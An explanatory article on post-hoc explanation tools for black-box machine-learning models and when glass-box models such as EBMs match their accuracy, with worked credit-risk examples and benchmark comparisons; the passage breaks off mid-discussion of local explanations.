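# Post-hoc explanation tools for black-box models: accuracy, cost and business use

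## What post-hoc explanation tools are and what they promise

Post-hoc explanation tools are programs that explain the outputs of a machine-learning model that has already been trained. They exist because many models that predict well are too complex for a person to understand. For example, a bank's model may estimate an applicant's risk of default at 12% using a calculation that nobody at the bank can follow. The tool provides a simpler description, such as a list of the details in the application that raised or lowered the estimate.

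A lender could score loan applications with a scorecard, a table of points that staff can read and add up by hand. It could instead use a model that predicts defaults more accurately but that nobody can read, and attach an explanation tool to it. This second option is meant to reduce bad loans while still letting the lender understand the model well enough to check it, act on its outputs and give refused applicants a reason. But the lender also has to run the tool, and risks getting explanations that are not true of the model.

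### The scorecard and the black box

Both models work from features, which are input variables such as income or the number of late payments. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac described how a scorecard uses them in a comment printed with Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). His simplified example uses 24 numbers, a credit-card customer's monthly bills and payments over the last 12 months, to predict whether the customer will avoid serious arrears over the next six. Analysts turn these numbers into more informative features, such as how often in the last six months the customer was more than two months behind. They divide each feature into intervals and assign each interval a number of points. The score is the sum of these points, so anyone with the points table can see which entries lowered the score.

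A model learns from training data, which are past cases whose outcome the lender already knows. Analysts test it on other past cases, kept out of training. Without this separation, a complex model can fit chance patterns in its training cases and appear more accurate than it is. In one consulting project, Breiman had records of 30,000 chemical compounds and used 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. Even a good test result applies only to the population the data came from. Hoadley warned that customers change, and said that some of Fair, Isaac's core products were redeveloped every 18 to 24 months.

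A common measure on test data for yes-or-no outcomes such as default is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two defaulters risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and three customers who repaid risks of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The model correctly orders five of the six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, missing only 0.4 against 0.5, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC measures only how well the model orders cases. *CredWise* (2026), a description of a credit-risk system, points out that a model may rank applicants well while its probabilities are off, which matters to a lender that uses them to set interest rates.

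The more accurate model in the lender's choice would probably be a set of boosted trees or a neural network. A single decision tree is easy to read because it is a series of yes-or-no questions ending in a prediction. Boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, often hundreds, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Late payments may appear in dozens of trees, each time combined with different features, so no single path contains the reason for the score. Breiman, writing about a related method in which 100 trees vote, called tracing the vote "a Herculean task". Businesses commonly use these models. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported uses of AI, far more than any other type of model.

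A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions, and an automated procedure sets the weights. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) attribute the difficulty of reading such models to their size, the spread of information over many internal units, and the interactions between features. Because of these interactions, the effect of a late payment can depend on income, the age of the account and everything else in the file, whereas the scorecard deducts the same number of points for every customer.

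A model can also be unreadable because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for both cases, which is useful because a buyer of software is in much the same position either way. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms told the Bank of England that they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because of models bought from outside. In the 2026 edition, vendors supply 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, and only 24% of firms say they know these third-party systems in depth, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. Some explanation tools only need to send a model inputs and collect its outputs, so they can work on a vendor's model too, if the vendor permits enough queries.

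### What counts as an explanation

A glass-box model is one whose whole calculation a person can read. In a scorecard, for example, the reason for a score of 610 is the list of points that add up to 610. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained model, such as a chart of how much each feature moved a boosted-tree score. In *How can we provide post-hoc explanations for black-box AI models?*, a guide for practitioners, Lin calls glass-box explanations exact and post-hoc ones approximate, and warns that post-hoc explanations may vary between runs or when the input data change slightly.

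The boundary between the two is less clear than their names suggest. Hoadley considered his company's products very interpretable, yet the more sophisticated ones split customers into 10 to 20 segments and used up to 100 characteristics. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, note that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction that hundreds of features contribute to, even if they can inspect every weight. A lender that wants a glass box has to check that its own staff can understand it.

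Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as "two missed payments raised this applicant's estimated risk by six percentage points." A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as "across all applicants, missed payments affect the score more than any other feature." Neither can replace the other. For example, missed payments may matter most across all applicants but play no part in the refusal of an applicant who has never missed one. Both quoted explanations are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its share in the output. This is the form most business users see.

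Faithfulness and plausibility are the most important properties to distinguish when deciding whether to trust an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. If a tool reports "refused because of high debt" when the model relied on the applicant's postcode, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows the model's real grounds. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

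People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Showing that users do better with explanations than without them is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. Explanations of the newest systems can also be convincing without being faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*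 (2026) describes explanations of language models that are fluent and persuasive but miss the computations that influenced the output.

### How the tools came about

The main ideas date from 2001 to 2019, before the current generation of AI systems. Breiman's 2001 essay divided statisticians into two cultures. A large majority assumed a simple model of how the data arose, while a small minority treated that process as unknown and judged a model by its predictions. He sided with the minority and advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards, which is the post-hoc approach in outline. DARPA, the US military's research agency, formulated a programme on the problem in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. The programme became known for a chart that placed deep learning high on performance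 and low on explainability, and decision trees low on performance and high on explainability. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call the graph "notional", and Rudin objected that it was not based on data. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, which uses a simple model to imitate a black box near one case. Lundberg and Lee followed in 2017 with SHAP, presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which uses a rule from game theory to divide an output among the features. Rudin's case against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions circulated in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2019.

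The tools from that period are still the standard ones. Among UK financial firms that used AI in 2024, 81% used some explainability method and 64% used Shapley-based explanations, which include SHAP. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes SHAP as often the first technique practitioners try, and both *CredWise* and *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) use it to explain models that predict default. Wide use shows that firms find the tools convenient or feel obliged to have them, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

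### The case for the tools

The argument for a black box with an explanation tool is a chain of claims, and a lender can test each of them.

The black box first has to predict better than the best readable model the lender could build. Crook and colleagues point out that complex models clearly outperform simpler ones in image recognition, speech and language. Their advantage is less certain on tables of customer data. Hoadley built a scorecard with 27 characteristics that slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same test sample. That was one data set and a network now at least 25 years old, and Hoadley did not expect the result to hold everywhere. But it does show that a lender cannot assume a black box is more accurate without measuring the difference.

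Another claim is that explanations help developers find faults sooner. Test scores can hide serious ones. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94.0% of its test data correctly but only 57.3% of web pages from elsewhere. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted it before they saw explanations and 3 did afterwards. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the fault, and snow is easy to recognise as irrelevant, whereas a misleading feature in a loan file may look relevant.

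Fast Forward Labs' *The Business Case for Machine Learning Interpretability* (2017) claims that insight into a model saves debugging time, but doesn't measure how much. Its most striking example is a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated such patients more intensively. Developers caught the error because they could read the model directly, so the example supports using glass-box models at least as much as it supports using post-hoc tools.

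The tools are also meant to help staff make decisions. Fast Forward Labs used LIME to build a prototype that listed reasons a subscription business was likely to lose a given customer, hoping that staff could intervene. This helps only if staff make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone. They could make worse ones if a tidy list of reasons leads them to accept a prediction they should question.

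Customers and regulators are another audience for explanations. US credit law, as quoted by Fast Forward Labs, requires disclosure of up to four key factors that lowered a consumer's score, and feature attribution looks well suited to producing that list. The list may not mean anything to the person who receives it, however. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) studied how different kinds of explanation affect consumers' comprehension and confidence, and their judgement of credit decisions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey in which firms often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting.

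Finally, the gains have to exceed the cost. This claim depends on the others, though not equally on each. The lender can drop both the black box and the tool if the scorecard is just as accurate. If the black box is more accurate, the tool may still be worth its cost even if it helps only the black box's developers.

### Cost and unfaithfulness

Computing time is the most visible resource these tools use. In 2016 LIME took just under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain one from an image network. At three seconds each, explaining the predictions for 100,000 loan applications would have taken that laptop three and a half days. Faster hardware and better algorithms have since changed these figures, but people's work is harder to reduce. Somebody has to set the tool up, read its output and decide what to do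 about it. Rudin observes that when something looks wrong, there are two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

Unfaithfulness is the more serious objection because it can undo each of the benefits. A developer may spend a week repairing a feature that the model hardly uses. A refused applicant may pay off a credit card because the letter named card debt, apply again, and be turned down for the same undisclosed reason. Rudin argues that some unfaithfulness is unavoidable, since an explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it. Crook and colleagues reply that the objection applies most to tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs, and that methods that use its internal workings can be more faithful. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life without first proving that no readable model comes close to it in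 accuracy.

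## Deciding whether a black box is needed

The accuracy gap is the difference in predictive performance between the best black-box model and the best glass-box model on the same task. If a lender's boosted trees reach an AUROC of 0.79 and its best glass-box model reaches 0.78, the gap is 0.01. The lender can measure the gap on its own records before it spends anything on explanation tools.

### How to measure the accuracy gap

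The glass-box model is worth building first and building well, because a weak one makes almost any black box look necessary. Rudin raised this problem with DARPA's chart, asking whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep-learning model and conclude that readable models are less accurate. Good candidates today include logistic regression on carefully built features, short rule lists, and the explainable boosting machine described below.

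Before comparing models, the lender should write down the largest loss of accuracy it would accept for a readable model. Once people know the size of the gap, they can argue that almost any gap is negligible or decisive. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) set their limit at 0.005 AUROC in advance. They then tested for non-inferiority, which requires the whole range of plausible losses to stay below the limit. With the same limit, an estimated loss of 0.002 passes if the plausible range is 0 to 0.004 but fails if the range extends to 0.006, in which case the lender needs more data before it can decide.

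Both models have to score the same held-out cases, and nobody should use those cases to choose either model's settings. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained on 60% of their data, chose settings on another 20% and tested on the last 20%, repeating the process with five random splits. Small datasets need a design that uses the data more efficiently. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) divided each dataset into five parts, used each part once as the test set, and chose the settings by splitting the remaining four parts again. No case therefore influenced the settings of the model that scored it.

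The next check is for target leakage, which is the use of inputs that result from the outcome and would not be available when the prediction is needed. Suppose a lender's records include the number of calls from its collections department. The number is high for past customers who defaulted and zero for every new applicant, so it makes a model look excellent in testing but doesn't help it in use. Leakage can be less obvious. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports finding it in its own data, Portuguese school records used to predict which students would fail their final year. The counts of absences and earlier failures covered all three years of school, including the final year. The lender has to check when each value was recorded, remove any doubtful features and train both models again.

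Finally, the lender has to convert the gap into errors. An AUROC gap of 0.01 means that the weaker model wrongly orders one more pair in every hundred, but it doesn't show how many more bad loans the lender would make. To find that out, the lender needs to fix the number of applicants it will refuse and count how many defaulters each model catches among them. Bell and colleagues show that the choice of measure can change the size of the gap. One of their tasks was to identify houses worth at least $645,000, to help tax assessors who could inspect only a quarter of all houses choose which to visit. Over all houses, the best black box was right 89% of the time and the best readable model 88%. Among the quarter of houses that each model scored highest, about 85% of the black box's choices were worth at least $645,000, compared with about 78% of the readable model's, a difference of about 70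 houses per 1,000 inspections. On the school data, the best models of each kind tied at 77% on the same measure.

If the loss stays within the limit, the lender can use the glass box. If it doesn't, the lender at least knows how many errors the black box would avoid, and can compare that with the cost of running and explaining it.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a glass-box model that often comes close to boosted trees in accuracy. It is a type of generalised additive model, which makes a prediction by adding up separate contributions. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, give the general formula. With terms for single features and pairs only, it is:

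g(E[y]) = β + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability of default. The starting value β is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one feature contributes at each of its values, and each fⱼₖ is a two-way table for a pair of features. The function g converts E[y] to a scale on which these contributions can be added. For yes-or-no outcomes this is usually the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

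Suppose β is −3.0, which on its own corresponds to a 4.7% risk of default. An applicant's late payments add 0.9, her income subtracts 0.3 and the age of her account adds 0.2. The table for late payments and account age together adds 0.2, because late payments are a worse sign on a new account than on an old one. This small model uses only these five numbers, which add up to −2.0, a risk of about 12%.

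Training works like ordinary boosting, except that each small tree may use only one feature. The algorithm fits a tree on late payments to the current errors, then a tree on income to the remaining errors, and cycles through all the features many times, making a small correction each time. Since the trees for late payments use no other feature, they add up to a single curve that an analyst can plot. A procedure called FAST then ranks pairs of features by how much each pair would reduce the remaining errors, and the algorithm learns tables for the best few. Krishnamoorthy's tests allowed five pairs.

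A standard EBM cannot represent a pattern that depends on three features at once. Krishnamoorthy points out that FAST may also overlook a pair if neither feature is informative alone. EBMs can also be large. Across his 40 datasets, they averaged 3,273 table cells, about as many as the 3,415 end points in the trees of LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree program. The cells are much easier to read than the trees because they form curves that a person can look at one by one, but there are too many cells to keep in mind at once.

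A lender that needs a shorter model than the EBM can use RuleFit, which takes rules from a set of trees and weights them in a linear model. In the same tests, RuleFit used 131 terms on average, and its mean AUROC was 0.9118, slightly below the EBM's 0.9188.

A black box can also help to build the glass box. Jia and colleagues gave each dataset to TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. They used an explanation method to find which features TabPFN combined in its predictions, then gave those combinations, including some of three features, to an EBM. The resulting EBMs predicted better than EBMs with pairs chosen by FAST. Errors in the explanation method can reduce the EBM's accuracy, but they cannot misinform a customer, because the model in use is still the EBM.

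### What the comparisons have found

In 2022 Sofie Goethals, David Martens and Theodoros Evgeniou published a comparison of readable "white box" models and black boxes on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The white boxes were decision trees, rule sets and logistic regressions, all capped at seven elements because people can keep only about seven things in mind. The black boxes were neural networks, random forests and support vector machines, as well as trees, rule sets and regressions with more than 50 elements. The researchers also trained surrogate models, simple models that imitate a black box's outputs.

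They defined three quantities. The cost of comprehensibility is how much better the best black box performs than the best white box trained directly on the data. The cost of explainability is how much better the black box performs than the best surrogate. The benefit of explaining is how much better the surrogate performs than the directly trained white box. If the black box scores 0.80, the surrogate 0.77 and the white box 0.76, these quantities are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. A surrogate can outperform the white box even though it learns from the black box's predictions instead of the actual outcomes, because the black box can smooth out noise in the training data and leave a cleaner pattern to learn. On average, surrogates did slightly better than directly trained white boxes, but the improvement was clear only on datasets where a black box had performed best.

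The best black box had a higher F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, than the white box on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%). The difference was usually small, though the black box was far ahead on a few datasets and the white box was far ahead on a few others. INSEAD's article *Does Making AI More Accurate Make It Harder to Understand?*, by Evgeniou, François Candelon and Martens, however, reports that companies could use a white box "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of the datasets. The research paper's figure includes every dataset on which the black box led, however small the lead. The article's figure covers datasets on which a white box would do without a loss of accuracy, but the article gives no threshold for what counts as a loss. By the paper's count, the white box did at least as well on only 28 datasets (31%). Anyone who quotes "70%" from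 this study should say which of the two claims they mean.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It included neither boosted trees nor EBMs, so the black-box and interpretable groups each lacked a leading method. It also chose the best model of each kind by its score on the test data, which makes every chosen model look somewhat better than it would on new cases.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026) helps with choosing a glass box. It compared readable methods on 216 real datasets, with nine methods on 137 tasks of predicting a number and seven on 79 yes-or-no tasks. The EBM ranked first at predicting numbers. On yes-or-no tasks it had a slight advantage, but the results of most other methods overlapped heavily, and properties such as the number of cases or features did not reliably predict which method would do best. A lender predicting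 default should therefore try several glass boxes. The comparison included no black boxes, so it does not measure the accuracy gap between them and glass boxes.

Krishnamoorthy's study of July 2026 does measure the gap, on 24 real datasets and 16 artificial ones. The EBM had a mean AUROC of 0.9188, LightGBM 0.9174 and XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, 0.9168. On the real datasets alone LightGBM led narrowly, with 0.9094 against 0.9080 for the EBM. The averages conceal a good deal of variation, as these eight real datasets from the study illustrate:

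| Dataset | Cases | EBM | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 690 | 0.938 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| FICO home-equity credit | 9,871 | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.923 |
| Credit-card default | 30,000 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Telecoms customer loss | 7,043 | 0.850 | 0.848 | 0.849 |
| Hepatitis | 155 | 0.843 | 0.796 | 0.781 |
| Speech sounds (phoneme) | 5,404 | 0.926 | 0.945 | 0.961 |
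| Wine quality | 6,497 | 0.857 | 0.885 | 0.910 |

On the four credit datasets, the EBM either beats the best black box or comes within 0.002 of it. On wine quality it trails by 0.053, which would be a serious loss in most businesses. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the EBM compares. Krishnamoorthy allowed XGBoost and LightGBM at most 200 trees, and tuning usually chose the larger of the two available sizes, so bigger models might have done better. But the EBM's training rounds were also limited, and Krishnamoorthy was proposing his own method, so he had no obvious reason to favour the EBM.

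### When the features matter more than the model

The heart-attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, from September 2026, illustrates the whole procedure in detail. The team used data from 442,067 people who answered a US telephone health survey in 2022 to identify the 5.68% who said a doctor had ever diagnosed them with a heart attack. Earlier studies of this survey commonly reported an AUROC of about 0.89, and the team wanted to know how much of that came from leakage.

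The team sorted 39 features by their risk of leakage before fitting anything, then trained ten models: two forms of logistic regression, a random forest, three boosted-tree programs, a neural network, an EBM and two pretrained models for tables. With all the features, every model scored between 0.8905 and 0.8933. The team then removed two features, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan. Both are likely to follow from heart trouble that doctors already know about, so they help little in finding undiagnosed people. Without them, every model's score fell by about 0.05, to between 0.8395 and 0.8440.

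The EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, and the best model, a pretrained one called TabICL, scored 0.8440. The EBM passed the non-inferiority test against all nine other models. This is weak evidence for the EBM in particular, because the test's limit was 0.005 and the best and worst models differed by only 0.0045. Ordinary logistic regression, at 0.8405, was also within 0.005 of the best model. The two leaking features made about eleven times as much difference as the choice among the ten models.

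Leakage would have made any of the models look much better than it was, but it didn't give black boxes a false advantage. The models' scores were even closer together with the leaking features than without them. A firm that bought either type of model because of a 0.89 score would have been disappointed.

The team also applied the 2022 models, unchanged, to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, using the 34 features available in both years. CatBoost, the best of the boosted-tree programs, had an AUROC of 0.8410 and the EBM 0.8395. At thresholds set on the 2022 data, the EBM correctly flagged 85.9% of people who had had a heart attack and CatBoost 85.8%, a difference of roughly 20 people out of 23,400. The EBM wrongly flagged 34.4% of everyone else and CatBoost 33.9%, so the EBM raised about 2,000 more false alarms than CatBoost's roughly 138,000. Those extra false alarms would matter little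 if the follow-up were a leaflet, but more if it were a scan.

The study identifies survivors who already know they had a heart attack, which is easier than predicting who will have one. Some leakage may also remain, for instance from how recently a person had a check-up. The data for both years come from the same survey, so the results may not carry over to hospital records, let alone to loans.

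### Where black boxes are ahead

Other tests are much less favourable to the EBM. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark for tabular data, rates methods with the Elo system used in chess. A 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of comparisons (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In the 2025 results, the EBM had 1,292 points after tuning and combining several versions, against 1,532 for LightGBM and 1,569 for the leader, a neural network called RealMLP. By the Elo formula, LightGBM's 240-point lead corresponds to beating the EBM on about 80% of comparisons.

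Elo is based on how often a method wins and ignores the margin, so a method could earn a high rating by winning every time by 0.001. *TabArena* therefore also reports improvability, the percentage by which the best method on each dataset reduces a given method's error, averaged over datasets. This was 14.4% for the EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM. If an EBM has an AUROC of 0.90 and error means the distance from 1, cutting the error by 14.4% would raise the AUROC to about 0.914. The comparison is demanding, because the best method can differ between datasets and nobody knows in advance which it will be. Even so, these results make it hard to claim that EBMs generally equal the best black boxes. They are compatible with near ties on credit data, but a lender's own data may not behave like the public credit datasets.

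The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. A user supplies past cases with known outcomes along with the new cases, and the network predicts the new outcomes without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that came eleventh, with 1,676 points, on a recent version of the benchmark that covered 51 datasets and 99 methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets where the task was to predict a category, against 0.828 for XGBoost. Jia and colleagues also found TabPFN ahead of XGBoost on a collection of small datasets where the task was to predict a number. Among six models, TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, their improved EBM 2.26 and XGBoost 3.30, which put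 the EBM between the two black boxes.

Foundation models aren't always more accurate. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on small datasets about diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), but XGBoost did better on two collections of intensive-care records (0.819 against 0.792 and 0.792 against 0.759). In the heart-attack study, TabICL was only 0.001 better than the EBM and took far longer to score the same people. But Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested early foundation models, and newer ones have since overtaken them on the benchmarks, so a lender that measured its accuracy gap in 2024 should measure it again.

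Developers are also trying to make foundation models easier to inspect. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the final layer of such a model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. On 55 datasets, the modified models performed about as well as existing ones. A loan officer could see which earlier customers counted most towards a score. But the model is only partly transparent, because the officer still couldn't see why the network treated those customers as similar.

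For images, audio and free text, the comparison is usually much shorter, because a readable model needs meaningful features and a single pixel means nothing by itself. INSEAD's article names face detection, image-based diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and generative AI as areas where a black box may be the only feasible option. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she accepts that deep learning brings major gains there. A lender whose application form is an ordinary table could still face this question if it wanted to use recorded calls or the text of letters.

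### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as age, income or number of past arrests. She says there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones once analysts have prepared these features well. One of her examples is COMPAS, a secret commercial model that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. She reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is as accurate as COMPAS.

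She also argues that readable models can end up more accurate, because their developers learn from them. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, inspection records and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and reprocessing it. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful features. This is an important objection to benchmarks, which compare methods on fixed tables and so leave out improvements based on what a developer might have noticed. But users of explanation tools claim the same advantage for black boxes, so the example is clearer evidence against unexplained black boxes than against explained ones.

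Her more general argument is that limited data can rarely single out one best model, because a great many different models usually predict almost equally well. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read. This gives a reason to expect that a search for a readable model will succeed. It also fits the 2022 comparison, in which black boxes tended to have a smaller advantage on noisier data. Noise makes good models harder to tell apart, so more of them, including simple ones, come close to the best.

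The argument doesn't guarantee that a good readable model exists for any particular dataset. How many models count as "almost equally good" depends on how much loss a lender will accept. On the wine data, an EBM falls well outside any strict limit. Even when a good readable model exists, finding it may take a lot of computing time. Billa and colleagues found that an algorithm that searches for the best possible small tree took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree algorithm. Its trees were smaller but didn't predict better.

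This also affects Rudin's proposed rule for high-stakes decisions, which requires proof that no readable model performs nearly as well as the black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning* acknowledges that firms would probably rarely, if ever, use black boxes for these decisions under such a rule. Literal proof is close to impossible because nobody can test every readable model. A workable version would require firms to document which readable models they tried, how much they tuned each one, and how far the best one fell short of the black box.

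Bell and colleagues question whether people understand glass boxes better, as both sides tend to assume. They ran two surveys of 168 people each, one with education workers and the school data, the other with property workers and the house data. Each participant used one black box and one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula. Some saw the black box with SHAP explanations and some without, and everyone saw a general ranking of the features. Participants had to predict the model's output for a particular student or house and identify the feature that most influenced its output overall.

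There was no statistically significant difference between black boxes and readable models as groups on either task. Participants found the readable models more confusing. They did worst at naming the most important feature when they had a decision tree, because many chose the feature at the top of the diagram. On the school data, they predicted the black box's output best when they had no SHAP explanation.

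The result is narrower than it may seem. A person can guess a model's output correctly from a ranking of features without knowing how the model reached it, and the participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey. Bell and colleagues also say that the question about the most important feature confused some people, who answered for the individual case instead of the whole model. An auditor with a week and the full formula of a linear model can check things the survey didn't ask about, such as whether the model uses a forbidden feature. But a loan officer who has ten minutes with a glass-box model may understand it no better than a black box, so the lender should test the model with its loan officers before counting their understanding as a benefit.

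## Choosing an explanation method and computing it

A lender that keeps its black-box model can choose from dozens of explanation methods, which may give different numbers for the same model and applicant. The easiest way to choose is to start from the question someone needs answered. A risk manager may want to know what the model relies on overall. A loan officer may ask why one applicant got such a high score, and the applicant may care more about what would have changed the decision. An auditor may want a short rule that approximates the whole model.

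A model small enough to check by hand shows how the methods differ. Suppose it estimates the risk of default, in per cent, as:

risk = 10 + 10D + 15L + 5S + 20DL

D is 1 if the applicant has high debt, L is 1 if she has made a late payment recently, and S is 1 if her credit history is short. Otherwise each is 0. The last term, an interaction, adds 20 points only when the applicant has both high debt and a recent late payment. The lender refuses anyone with a risk of 35 or more.

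| High debt (D) | Late payment (L) | Short history (S) | Risk (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 55 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 | refuse |

This formula is simple enough to understand without a tool, so anyone can check a tool's answer against it. The result to explain is the 60% risk for the applicant in the last row, who has all three problems.

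### What the model relies on overall

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature becomes useless. An analyst first measures the model's error on test cases. She then shuffles one column, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's value for that feature, and measures the error again:

importance of a feature = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

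She repeats this with several random shuffles, takes the average and moves on to the next feature.

Suppose the eight types of applicant are equally common and the formula gives their true risks. Shuffling D changes its value for half of the applicants. Their scores move by 10 points if they have no late payment and by 30 if they have one. The squares of these changes, 100 and 900, average 500. The other half of the applicants keep their old value, so the mean squared error rises by 250. The same calculation gives 362.5 for late payments and 12.5 for short history. The model therefore relies most on late payments, then on debt, and very little on credit history length.

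The method assumes that the shuffled applicants are realistic enough for the model's outputs to be meaningful. If people with high debt usually also pay late, shuffling produces many applicants of a kind that was rare in the training data. The result also applies only to the model as trained. When two features contain much the same information, a model may rely heavily on one, yet predict just as well if the lender retrains it without that feature.

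Software for boosted trees often reports other importance figures, such as how many times the trees split on a feature (split count) or how much those splits reduced the training error (gain). Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show that these can be misleading. In their example, one tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A second tree is the same except that it adds 10 for anyone with a cough. Cough clearly matters more than fever in the second tree, but gain and split count both rank it lower, while permutation importance ranks the two correctly.

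A ranking doesn't show in which direction a feature moves the score. Partial dependence does. The analyst sets a feature to the same value for every applicant, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's outputs. For a feature j and a value v, with n applicants, this is:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other features of applicant i)

Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve, for example of average risk against income. In the loan model, the average risk is 20 when everyone has D = 0 and 40 when everyone has D = 1, so high debt adds 20 points on average. For an individual applicant, it adds 10 points without a late payment and 30 with one. Partial dependence is therefore a good summary only when a feature has a similar effect on everybody. It also relies on the same artificial combinations of features as permutation importance.

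*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends plots with one dot per case, in which interactions appear as vertical scatter. In its mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raises the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. These plots also show features that have low average importance but matter a great deal for a few people, such as an extreme result on a medical test.

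Lin warns against reading partial dependence causally. The curve shows how the model's output changes with the recorded debt. It doesn't establish that paying off debt makes a customer less likely to default, and a model trained on past records may predict this effect incorrectly.

### Why one applicant got her score

The simplest local method is to change one of the applicant's features at a time and see how far the score falls. Without high debt, her risk would be 30, a drop of 30 points. Without the late payment it would be 25, a drop of 35, and without the short history it would be 55, a drop of 5. Each drop correctly measures the effect of changing that feature alone. But the drops add up to 70, and her score is only 50 points higher than that of an applicant with none of these problems. The extra 20 comes from the interaction between the debt and the late payment, which the method counts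 twice because removing either one eliminates it.

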